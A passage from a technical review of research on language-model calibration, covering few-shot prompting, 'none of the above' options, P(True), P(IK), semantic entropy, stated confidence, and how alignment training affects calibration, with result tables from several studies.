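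The reason these models did better than GPT-3 is less clear. It cannot be size, since GPT-3 was more than three times as large as the largest of them. More training text and more code are plausible causes, particularly if code teaches a model to use letters as labels. Some of the apparent improvement may also come from the choice of measure, since the GPT-3 study used subject averages and the later one used ECE.

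### Worked examples

Kadavath and colleagues found that their models were typically well calibrated zero-shot and better calibrated with five examples. They drew the examples at random from the test sets. On BIG-bench, the examples came from the same task as the question, so the model could learn from them which sort of answer was usually right as well as the format. On MMLU, they came from all subjects mixed together, so they gave it little information about the question's subject.

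Examples do not always improve calibration. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA-30B, a base model, on text classification. In the next table, the task in AG News is to classify news by topic, and the task in RTE and CB is to judge whether one text follows from another. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then ECE in points.

| Examples in prompt | AG News | RTE | CB |
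|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0 / 26.1 | 67.2 / 2.3 | 50.0 / 6.9 |
| 1 | 83.0 / 4.3 | 74.2 / 5.1 | 69.6 / 31.2 |
| 2 | 81.7 / 4.9 | 74.7 / 6.0 | 78.9 / 21.6 |
| 4 | 82.1 / 4.9 | 74.8 / 4.8 | 81.4 / 19.2 |
| 8 | 85.5 / 4.7 | 75.2 / 5.8 | 79.6 / 18.1 |

On AG News, a single example more than doubled accuracy and removed most of the calibration error, probably because the zero-shot prompt had not made clear what kind of answer to give. On RTE, where the model already did fairly well, examples raised accuracy but made calibration slightly worse.

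On CB, the first example raised the ECE from 6.9 to 31.2, and seven more brought it down only to 18.1. At the peak, LLaMA was right 69.6% of the time, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 30.4. LLaMA must therefore have been underconfident on some of its answers.

The study concludes that examples tend to make calibration worse before they improve it. Its CB results show the worsening more clearly than the improvement, since the ECE with eight examples was still far above its zero-shot value.

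*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) reports a similar mismatch for GPT-3 on questions without answer options. With 2 examples instead of 64, accuracy was 5.8 points lower but calibration was better. Examples seem to help calibration most when they clarify the format. Once the format is clear, further examples can raise accuracy without improving calibration.

### "None of the above"

A model can distribute its probability well among the listed options without detecting whether any of them is right. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". On MMLU, the last option is (D), so "none of the above" was correct whenever the original (D) had been, which is about a quarter of the time if the right answers are evenly spread.

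Accuracy fell sharply and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" far too rarely, and neither five nor 20 worked examples corrected this. The result with 20 is stronger evidence because, if the option is right a quarter of the time, about one in four sets of five examples would include no case where it was right, while a set of 20 would include five on average.

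Suppose the three remaining options of such a question, judged one at a time, have probabilities of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 of being right. "None of the above" should then get 0.92. A model that only compares the three concrete options would give the first one 0.05/0.08, or about 0.63. The experiment suggests that the models did something closer to this, and that comparing listed options is easier for them than judging each one independently.

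Some of the loss may have come from the questions themselves. Kadavath and colleagues considered the change sensible for the vast majority of MMLU questions. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, had GPT-4o check this under written guidelines, but it accepted the change for 73% of questions in science, technology and mathematics and only about half in the social sciences. In one rejected question, the right term for an unborn animal with the basic structure of its kind is "fetus". Without that option, "embryo" looks reasonable, so "none of the above" is no longer clearly right.

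The weakness remained when Tam and colleagues kept only questions suited to a "none of the above" option. They tested 28 models, most of them aligned, and had them reason step by step before answering. Accuracy fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was the right answer but hardly changed when it was a wrong one. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Alignment and reasoning had evidently not removed the problem. People have the same problem. In an earlier study that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was correct.

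The loss was much smaller in college mathematics than in business ethics. Tam and colleagues attribute this to the fact that in mathematics one can work out the answer and then notice that it is missing, while in ethics one has to compare the options. This supports the view that Kadavath and colleagues' result reflects a difficulty with judging options independently.

They also used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on questions that included "none of the above" as an option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Part of the gain therefore came from choosing the option more often, whether or not it was correct.

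How often a model selects "none of the above" also depends on how plausible the wrong options are. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested recent models built for choosing from lists, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions. When the list held only random wrong choices, the models selected "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. They did so 7% to 37% of the time on lists from the legal dataset ECtHR, which used each case's own wrong options. These are not base models, but the comparison shows that easy wrong options can hide a model's failure to select "none of the above".

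### True or false

Kadavath and colleagues had more success when they asked about one answer at a time. They gave the model a question and a proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was right, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". For each multiple-choice question, they made one prompt with the correct answer and one with a randomly chosen wrong answer.

On BIG-bench, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated in this format except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident. Calibration and accuracy both improved with model size. So the largest model could judge a single answer reasonably well when asked to, but it failed to use such judgements to conclude that every listed option was wrong.

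The result depends on exactly half of the proposed answers being correct. If a smaller share were correct, the same probabilities would be too high. Among answers to which a calibrated model gives 0.8 in this test, four are right for every one that is wrong. If the test included all four options of each question, it would have three wrong answers for every right one, rather than one. Assuming the model gave the additional wrong answers similar probabilities, only four in seven of the answers at 0.8, or 57%, would be right.

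Kadavath and colleagues developed this format to ask a model about answers it had written. The share of those answers that are correct varies with the model and the task.

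## Confidence in free-form answers: self-evaluation and semantic entropy

When a model writes its own answer instead of choosing a lettered option, the probability of the text is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that GPT-3 assigns probabilities to ways of wording a claim, not to the claim itself. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings is possible for short answers, as Jiang and colleagues did with their paraphrases, but a complex claim has too many wordings to add up.

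Researchers therefore tried other ways to measure confidence. They asked the model to evaluate an answer it had written, trained it to predict whether it would succeed, compared many sampled answers, or trained it to state its confidence as a percentage. Several of these methods separate right answers from wrong ones quite well but give badly calibrated probabilities.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues applied their true-or-false format to the model's own output. They sampled an answer from the base model at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged, and then asked the model whether that answer was true. They called the probability the model assigned to "(A) True" P(True).

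The five tasks were answering trivia questions (TriviaQA), supplying the missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA), doing arithmetic, solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and writing short Python programs (HumanEval). For GSM8K, the model judged a whole written solution, not just the final number.

The zero-shot prompt for P(True) contained six fixed examples written by the researchers, none of them from the test sets. With this prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. On arithmetic, almost every sampled answer got a value above 50%, whether it was right or wrong. Even so, the 52-billion-parameter model gave noticeably higher values to right answers than to wrong ones.

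An extreme case shows how both can be true. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and P(True) is 0.55 for every right answer and 0.45 for every wrong one. The AUROC is 1, because every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The ECE is 45 points, because accuracy is 100% at a confidence of 0.55 and 0% at a confidence of 0.45.

Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included 20 examples from the task. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. One likely reason is that the examples show how often answers to this kind of question are right. A model that sees four true answers in 20 can lower all its probabilities without changing their order, which leaves the AUROC the same.

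It is harder for a model to judge its own answers than the options in a multiple-choice test, because even its wrong answers are plausible by its own estimates. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models.

### Showing the model its other samples

P(True) improved further when the prompt included several of the model's own samples. Kadavath and colleagues drew five answers to each question, listed them all and asked about one. The prompt looks like this, with an invented question:

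```
Question: Which river flows through Vienna?
Here are some brainstormed ideas: The Danube
The Danube
The Rhine
Danube
The Inn
Possible Answer: The Rhine
Is the possible answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The possible answer is:
```

The list tells the model how often it gave each answer. Three of the five samples name the Danube, which counts against the Rhine.

The gain was large on the three short-answer tasks and smaller on GSM8K and HumanEval. Agreement is harder to see among long answers, since two correct programs, for example, rarely share the same text. That may explain the difference, although the study does not test it.

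Using both 20 examples and the extra samples gave the lowest Brier score on every task. But on GSM8K and HumanEval, answers given a P(True) above 50% seemed to be right more often with the fixed prompt than with 20 examples. The Brier scores also make small models look better than they are. A small model gets nearly every HumanEval problem wrong, so it can get a very low Brier score by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

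P(True) can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated in newer, aligned models. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) measured P(True) without examples for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and found an AUROC of 0.807 but an ECE of 21.9 points. A separate model trained on a record of Llama's right and wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.857 and an ECE of 1.7 points.

### P(IK): predicting success before answering

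P(True) can only be computed for a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model knows the answer, given only the question.

They added a small output layer, called a value head, which turns the network's internal state at the last token of the question into one probability. To make the training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They trained with cross-entropy, which is a proper loss, so the best output for this question is 2/3.

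They trained the value head and the rest of the model together. P(IK) therefore comes from a model fine-tuned for the task, whereas P(True) can come from an unmodified base model.

The label is the share of sampled answers that are correct, which does not always measure knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four.

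The next table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model when trained on TriviaQA alone and when trained on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions from GitHub. A question counts as known if more than half of the 30 samples were right.

| Tested on | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, TriviaQA only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
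| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

P(IK) was very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions. On other tasks, the ranking generally transferred better than the calibration, most clearly on arithmetic. The model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia questions, but its Brier score was worse. Training on arithmetic raised the AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.987 but cut the Brier score by almost four fifths, so most of the original error was probably in the calibration.

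Calibration failed on LAMBADA. The model gave nearly every question a low P(IK), and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% to every question. The ranking of questions by P(IK) also transferred poorly, with an AUROC of 0.606, only a little better than chance.

Wider training helped on every task, but for arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions, only the wider training included the task being tested. GSM8K was excluded from training in both cases, and its AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752. Calibration on GSM8K also improved, though the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

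P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions came without any background material. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18% with the question alone and 78% when the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came first. On GSM8K, correct hints raised P(IK), hints with faulty reasoning raised it less, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

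### Self-knowledge or the difficulty of the question

A high AUROC for P(IK) does not show that a model has information about itself. Three-digit multiplication is harder than one-digit addition for almost any language model, so a predictor could rank arithmetic questions well from the operation and the number of digits alone.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pre-training data. They trained both to predict P(IK) on TriviaQA and looked at questions that only one model answered correctly.

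| Average P(IK) | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, each model gave higher P(IK) values to the ones it could answer itself. P(IK) therefore measures more than general difficulty, which should have led both models to give higher values to the same set. But the differences are only 5 to 7 points, so much of P(IK) must reflect something the models share.

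In a second experiment, each model was trained to predict the other's successes. If a model has access to its own knowledge, it should predict its own successes better than the other model does. B predicted its own successes better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two models tied at 0.863 on A's successes.

Later work on aligned models found similar results. Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly, and Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suggest that such tests can hide self-knowledge because models agree on so many questions. In their tests, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so whether one model is right usually indicates whether the other is.

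One study trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three models and tested them only on questions where the models disagreed. On factual questions, a model's own states predicted its success about 5% better than another model's states did. On mathematics questions, its own states had no advantage. A model's states may contain some private information about whether it can recall a fact, but most of what these predictors use is available to other models too.

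### From the spread of answers to semantic entropy

A different approach is to sample many answers and use entropy to measure how much they vary. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out.

Kadavath and colleagues estimated entropy from 200 samples per question. On TriviaQA, entropy was lower for questions the model answered correctly. On HumanEval, it became a worse signal as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs, and entropy over strings increases with differences in wording as well as differences in answers.

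Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, addressed this with semantic entropy, which is the entropy over meanings. They tested it on OPT, a family of base models, at four sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and without any fine-tuning. The method has three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller network, DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the MNLI inference data, makes this judgement.
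3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

The check must run in both directions because, as an answer, "Paris" implies "a city in France" but not the reverse. It must also include the question, since "Paris" implies nothing by itself. When Kuhn and colleagues compared the groupings with 300 hand-labelled examples per dataset, the network was right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA, a set of questions about a given paragraph.

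The next table shows three possible sets of answers to "What is the capital of France?" The last two are from Kuhn and colleagues.

| Answers and their probabilities | Entropy over strings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "France's capital is Paris" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

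In the first row, the model's probability is spread over different phrasings with the same meaning. The entropy over strings is the same in all three rows, so it can't distinguish uncertainty about phrasing from uncertainty about meaning.

### How well semantic entropy ranks answers

Kuhn and colleagues measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives AUROCs for the 30-billion-parameter model. Length-normalised entropy uses the average log-probability per token.

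| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.828 | 0.767 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers to a question contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Simply counting the meanings predicted whether the answer was right almost as well as length-normalised entropy did.

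Semantic entropy is slightly better than length-normalised entropy on both datasets, but its advantage on CoQA depends on how answers are marked. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as right if it overlapped sufficiently with the reference answer. When they required an exact match, the AUROCs on CoQA were almost equal, at 0.675 and 0.673. This is weak evidence against semantic entropy, because exact matching is too strict for CoQA, whose answers vary a lot in wording. On TriviaQA, the advantage remained under every marking rule they tried.

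They also found semantic entropy much better than P(True). The comparison is not quite fair to P(True), because their largest model was smaller than the one Kadavath and colleagues used and their prompt had ten examples instead of 20. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) later compared the methods on aligned models. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for length-normalised entropy and 0.687 for a simplified version of P(IK). P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may shrink in larger models.

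Semantic entropy beat length-normalised entropy by about 0.10 in this study and by at most 0.03 in the tests on OPT. Farquhar and colleagues asked for full sentences, while OPT's TriviaQA answers were usually a few words long. A sentence can be worded in more ways, so grouping answers by meaning corrects for more variation.

Grouping can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some samples gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. These answers agreed but were put in different groups, so the method indicated uncertainty. A more basic limit is that the method detects only errors that vary from sample to sample. If a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, such as a common misconception learned from the training text, the semantic entropy is zero.

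### Why these results do not show calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so none of these results shows whether OPT is calibrated. Semantic entropy is not a probability, so a value of 0.33 does not correspond to any expected share of right answers unless someone fits a conversion on labelled data. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) proposes a weaker requirement for such scores, called rank-calibration, under which lower uncertainty must go with higher accuracy on average.

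The formula Kuhn and colleagues used to estimate entropy from samples makes the values still harder to interpret. It averages −log p over the groups, giving each group equal weight. For the second row of the Paris table, this gives 1.20 instead of 0.33, because the unlikely answer "London" counts as much as "Paris". Farquhar and colleagues rescaled the group probabilities to add up to 1 and weighted each group by its probability. Even with equal weights, the scores can still rank questions correctly, because questions with more scattered answers tend to get higher scores.

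Kuhn and colleagues chose AUROC because, they argued, a Brier score would require the total probability of every phrasing of the right answer, which is impossible to compute for free text. But the share of samples that express one meaning can serve as a confidence score, and Nakkiran and colleagues later used it to test the calibration of base models.

Such a test also depends on the sampling temperature. Kuhn and colleagues sampled at 0.5, which gave the best AUROC. However, a low temperature makes the model's likely answers even more likely. If two one-word answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, sampling at 0.5 produces the first about 69% of the time. A model that was calibrated at temperature 1 would then look overconfident.

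Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that fixed temperatures of this kind produced miscalibrated confidence over meanings. Fitting one temperature on held-out questions improved calibration and the ranking. They tested instruction-tuned models, so their numbers are weak evidence about OPT, but the problem with a fixed temperature applies to any model.

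### Confidence stated in words

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write its confidence after its answer, as in "Confidence: 61%". This was the earliest work in which a language model stated calibrated probabilities for its own answers. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) had already studied verbal expressions of confidence in a chatbot, such as "I'm not sure, but". Only 14% of the chatbot's confident-sounding answers to trivia questions were right. The researchers trained a separate network to estimate whether an answer was correct and used its estimate to control how confident the reply sounded.

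Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model on about 10,000 arithmetic questions paired with its own answers. The target confidence for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, such as adding two three-digit numbers. Training covered mainly addition and subtraction. One test used multiplication and division, and the other used questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208.

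They compared the stated percentages with the probability of the answer's tokens and with an "indirect logit", which is P(True) after fine-tuning on right and wrong answers. They also tested confidence stated in one of five words, and a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence, fitted on the training questions. Each cell gives the calibration error in percentage points, calculated with equal-count bins, followed by the Brier score.

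| Confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number | 16.4 / 0.220 | 19.0 / 0.155 |
| Stated as one of five words | 24.0 / 0.290 | 10.6 / 0.127 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 33.7 / 0.374 | 9.4 / 0.104 |
| Indirect logit | 38.4 / 0.337 | 7.1 / 0.117 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 31.1 / 0.341 | 8.5 / 0.153 |

Stated confidence did best on questions with several right answers. As with free text, token probabilities are unsuitable for these questions because a model can divide its probability among many correct answers. If a model asked for a prime number spreads its probability evenly over ten primes, it is always right but gives each answer a probability of only 0.1. All the methods were underconfident on this test, because GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% here and only 21% on the training questions.

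On multiplication and division, the model's stated confidences had more than twice the calibration error of a single fixed confidence, but almost the same Brier score. Since the Brier score also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, the stated confidences must have carried some information that the fixed confidence lacked. Lin and colleagues describe the model as moderately calibrated on new kinds of question, but this overstates its calibration on this test.

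Most of these results describe a fine-tuned model, but one experiment used GPT-3 without fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues put up to 50 worked examples with confidences in the prompt and averaged the model's five most probable confidence tokens. GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated with few examples, began to improve at 25, and was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model at 50. Because 50 examples cover only a tiny part of the range of questions, they take this as tentative evidence that pre-training had already produced internal features related to whether an answer was right.

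## The same models before and after alignment

Testing one model before and after alignment training isolates the effect of that training better than comparing models that also differ in size and pre-training text. In most such tests, the aligned version is more overconfident. Researchers disagree about which stage of alignment is responsible, and the size of the change depends on how they prompt the model and measure its confidence.

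### RLHF and a single temperature

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested RLHF models trained from their own base models to be helpful and harmless. The models looked very poorly calibrated, but a single temperature, T = 2.5, largely corrected this on three evaluations. At that temperature, probabilities of 0.97 for one option and 0.01 for each of three others become about 0.68 and 0.11 each.

One temperature worked on all three evaluations, so RLHF had probably sharpened the probabilities by a similar factor on each. Much of the information needed for calibrated confidence must also have survived RLHF, since rescaling alone recovered it.

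Kadavath and colleagues were not surprised by the sharpening, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the outputs that earn the most reward. They call the test a quick experiment and show its results only as curves. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

### GPT-4

OpenAI published a better-known comparison in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, the ECE was 0.7 points for the pre-trained GPT-4 and 7.4 points for the post-trained model. Confidence was the probability the model gave each letter from A to D, and the ECE calculation included all four letters, not only the one the model chose.

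As in Jiang and colleagues' study, counting every answer option makes overconfidence look milder. GPT-4 answered 85.5% of the English MMLU questions correctly. A model with that accuracy that was completely certain of every answer would have an ECE of about 7.3 by this measure. The post-trained GPT-4 was close to certain of nearly every answer if the subset was about as easy as the whole test, but its overconfidence was less extreme if the subset was harder.

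The label on the second diagram refers to PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm often used in RLHF. But OpenAI gives no result for any intermediate stage, so the comparison cannot show whether RLHF or earlier training made calibration worse.

### Instruction tuning or RLHF

Zhu and colleagues measured calibration at each stage of training. For pre-training, they used Pythia, eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The models had to predict the next token at a random point in a text, predict the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answer MMLU questions by letter after five worked examples. They report ECE only in charts, so the direction of a change is easier to read than its size.

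On ordinary next-token prediction, every model had an ECE below 10 points and size made little difference. On names, larger models were more accurate and better calibrated. On MMLU, all eight models scored barely above chance, yet ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models' confidence moved into a lower and narrower range. A model scoring near chance can lower its ECE just by lowering its confidence, so this improvement does not require any knowledge of the subject. Longer pre-training also mostly improved calibration, although ECE on MMLU rose at the last saved checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

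For alignment, they fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on one of two instruction datasets, cut to the same size. These were Alpaca, which contains instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant, which contains conversations written by volunteers. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, most of all when they trained every parameter on Alpaca. Calibration continued to worsen over three passes through the data. With LoRA, ECE often rose by only about 0.1 points per pass.

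In one exception, after a single pass through the training data, the model trained on OpenAssistant and the one trained on Alpaca with LoRA were both better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA itself. A little instruction tuning may teach a model the multiple-choice format before longer training makes it overconfident. Zhu and colleagues blame Alpaca's repetitive content for its greater harm to calibration, and show that its responses cluster more tightly by meaning. However, the two datasets also differ in who wrote them, and the researchers did not vary diversity on its own.

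Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model and found no significant further change in ECE, even after three passes. This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless to calibration in general, because the starting model was already the worst calibrated of the group. They also used LoRA for the reinforcement learning, which limits damage to calibration according to their results, and they trained the reward model on responses ranked by GPT-4 rather than by people.

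Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Know When You're Wrong*. They argue that supervised fine-tuning promotes calibration because it uses cross-entropy, while reinforcement learning and DPO push the model towards certainty. To test this, they further trained the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, in three ways on the same data from seven benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning cut its average ECE from 16.3 to 3.4 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, made its confidence less reliable.

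The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used different kinds of supervised training data. Xie and colleagues trained on the tasks they later tested, with known right answers, much as Desai and Durrett had done with BERT. Alpaca contains thousands of unrelated instructions, each with one machine-written response. Training with cross-entropy pushes a model to match the probabilities of such responses, which need not match its chance of being right on MMLU. Xie and colleagues show that supervised training can repair calibration on a known task, but their experiment does not rule out that general instruction tuning harms it.

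Two other studies each followed a single model through several stages of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a base Mistral-7B with one version after supervised fine-tuning and another after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked Llama 3.1 8B through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. They found that supervised fine-tuning concentrated the model's probabilities on fewer first tokens, and that preference training then widened the gaps between its logits. Across the evidence as a whole, miscalibration is linked more often to preference training, but prolonged instruction tuning on narrow data can also cause it without preference training.

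### Confidence stated in words

An aligned model can also state its confidence when asked. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether this stated confidence is more trustworthy than the model's probabilities. They tested five aligned models on TriviaQA, the science exam questions of SciQ, and TruthfulQA.

Token probabilities were unavailable for most of these models, so Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common one as the model's own probability. For stated confidence, they asked the model for either one guess with a probability or four guesses with a probability each. When there were four, they scored the guess with the highest probability. Each cell gives ECE in points for the sampled share, one guess, and four guesses, in that order.

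| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 14.0 / 6.8 / 5.4 | 25.6 / 23.4 / 6.5 | 45.1 / 38.9 / 20.3 |
| GPT-4 | 7.8 / 2.4 / 4.1 | 21.9 / 20.1 / 5.6 | 44.5 / 35.0 / 19.8 |
| Claude 1 | 7.4 / 4.9 / 7.5 | 21.6 / 26.5 / 15.1 | 43.2 / 44.0 / 37.2 |
| Claude 2 | 8.9 / 7.2 / 7.2 | 18.1 / 20.4 / 4.8 | 40.9 / 34.5 / 27.4 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1 / 7.1 / 6.9 | 26.6 / 19.6 / 10.5 | 40.5 / 38.6 / 23.1 |

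(Tian and colleagues describe ECE as an average "(squared)" error, which leaves unclear whether they squared the gaps. The figures are safest to compare with each other.)

Tian and colleagues report that stated confidence often reduces ECE by about half. When the model gave four guesses, ECE fell by at least that much in eight of the fifteen cases. When it gave one guess, this happened in only three cases, all on TriviaQA, and for both Claude models on SciQ, stated confidence was worse than the sampled share. Much of the gain therefore comes from asking for alternatives. They compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong. Having the model reason step by step before stating its confidence did not help.

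Sampling only ten answers slightly inflates the most common answer's share. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one will make up 62% of ten samples on average. But using 20 samples did not meaningfully improve ChatGPT's results, so this explains little of the overconfidence.

A lower ECE did not always make confidence more useful. On TriviaQA, Claude 1's stated confidence for one guess had a lower ECE than confidence estimated from repeated sampling, but it was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Even the best-calibrated models had an ECE near 20 on TruthfulQA with four guesses. The comparison covers only aligned models. In a separate chart, Tian and colleagues show that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's probabilities, and that stated confidence recovered part of that loss.

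### Different measures, different answers

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base and aligned versions of open models from six families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They tested the models without worked examples on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine, common sense and the subjects of MMLU. They derived confidence in three ways: from the summed scores of all the tokens in an option's text, from the lowest-scoring token in that text, or from the option's letter.

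When they scored option texts by the sum, alignment sometimes lowered ECE. This happened for OLMo-7B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on HellaSwag, and for Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. The same models got worse or barely changed under static calibration error, a measure from Nixon and colleagues that counts every option instead of only the top one.

With the lowest-token method, alignment again produced some small improvements, the largest being a 6.3% relative reduction in static calibration error for Mistral-7B on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. With letters, alignment increased static calibration error for every model on every task. OLMo-7B always had the largest relative increase and Qwen2-72B the smallest. Oh and Hwang take this consistent order as a sign that each model's alignment data and method determine how much its calibration worsens.

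They call the combination of letters and static calibration error the stricter test and conclude that alignment does harm calibration. Another reading is that base models are best calibrated when they answer with letters. Jiang and colleagues' results showed that scores for option texts depend on length and wording, so a base model may already have a large error by that method. A rise from 4 points to 12 triples the error, while the same rise from 20 to 28 increases it by 40%. Relative changes will therefore look largest where the base model was well calibrated.

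Some later results show better calibration after instruction tuning. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of models on sorting users' requests by purpose, with no worked examples. Calibration got worse after tuning in five pairs and better in three. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest proportional improvement, with its ECE falling from 17.3 to 6.6, while Qwen2.5-3B's fell from 22.0 to 8.5. The study describes its confidence measure as approximate. The improvements are still plausible, because instruction tuning may clarify the task, as a single worked example seemed to do for LLaMA-30B on news topics.

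### Is the chat format to blame?

Aligned models normally receive their prompts in a chat template, which marks the user's messages and the assistant's. Most comparisons gave the aligned model this template and the base model plain text, so the format could explain part of the apparent harm to calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of alignment from that of format by also giving the aligned models the base models' plain prompt. They tested six open models on MMLU and used the probability of the option's letter as the measure of confidence. Each table cell gives accuracy in per cent, then ECE in points.

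| Model | Base | Aligned, plain prompt | Aligned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 / 6.6 | 68.8 / 11.8 | 69.1 / 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 / 5.7 | 78.6 / 8.0 | 79.3 / 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 / 4.3 | 69.8 / 24.0 | 73.0 / 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 / 4.0 | 82.1 / 11.3 | 83.2 / 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 / 6.2 | 57.0 / 38.4 | 58.1 / 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 / 10.3 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 74.5 / 24.5 |

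On average, alignment training raised ECE by 13.1 points and the template added another 2.7, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the training is the main cause. But the effects differed between model families. The template raised ECE almost as much as the training did for Llama 3.1 8B, and slightly more for the 70-billion-parameter version. The training had its large effects on Qwen and Gemma. With the template, Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 41.9% of the questions and had an ECE of 42.1, so it must have been nearly certain of all its answers.

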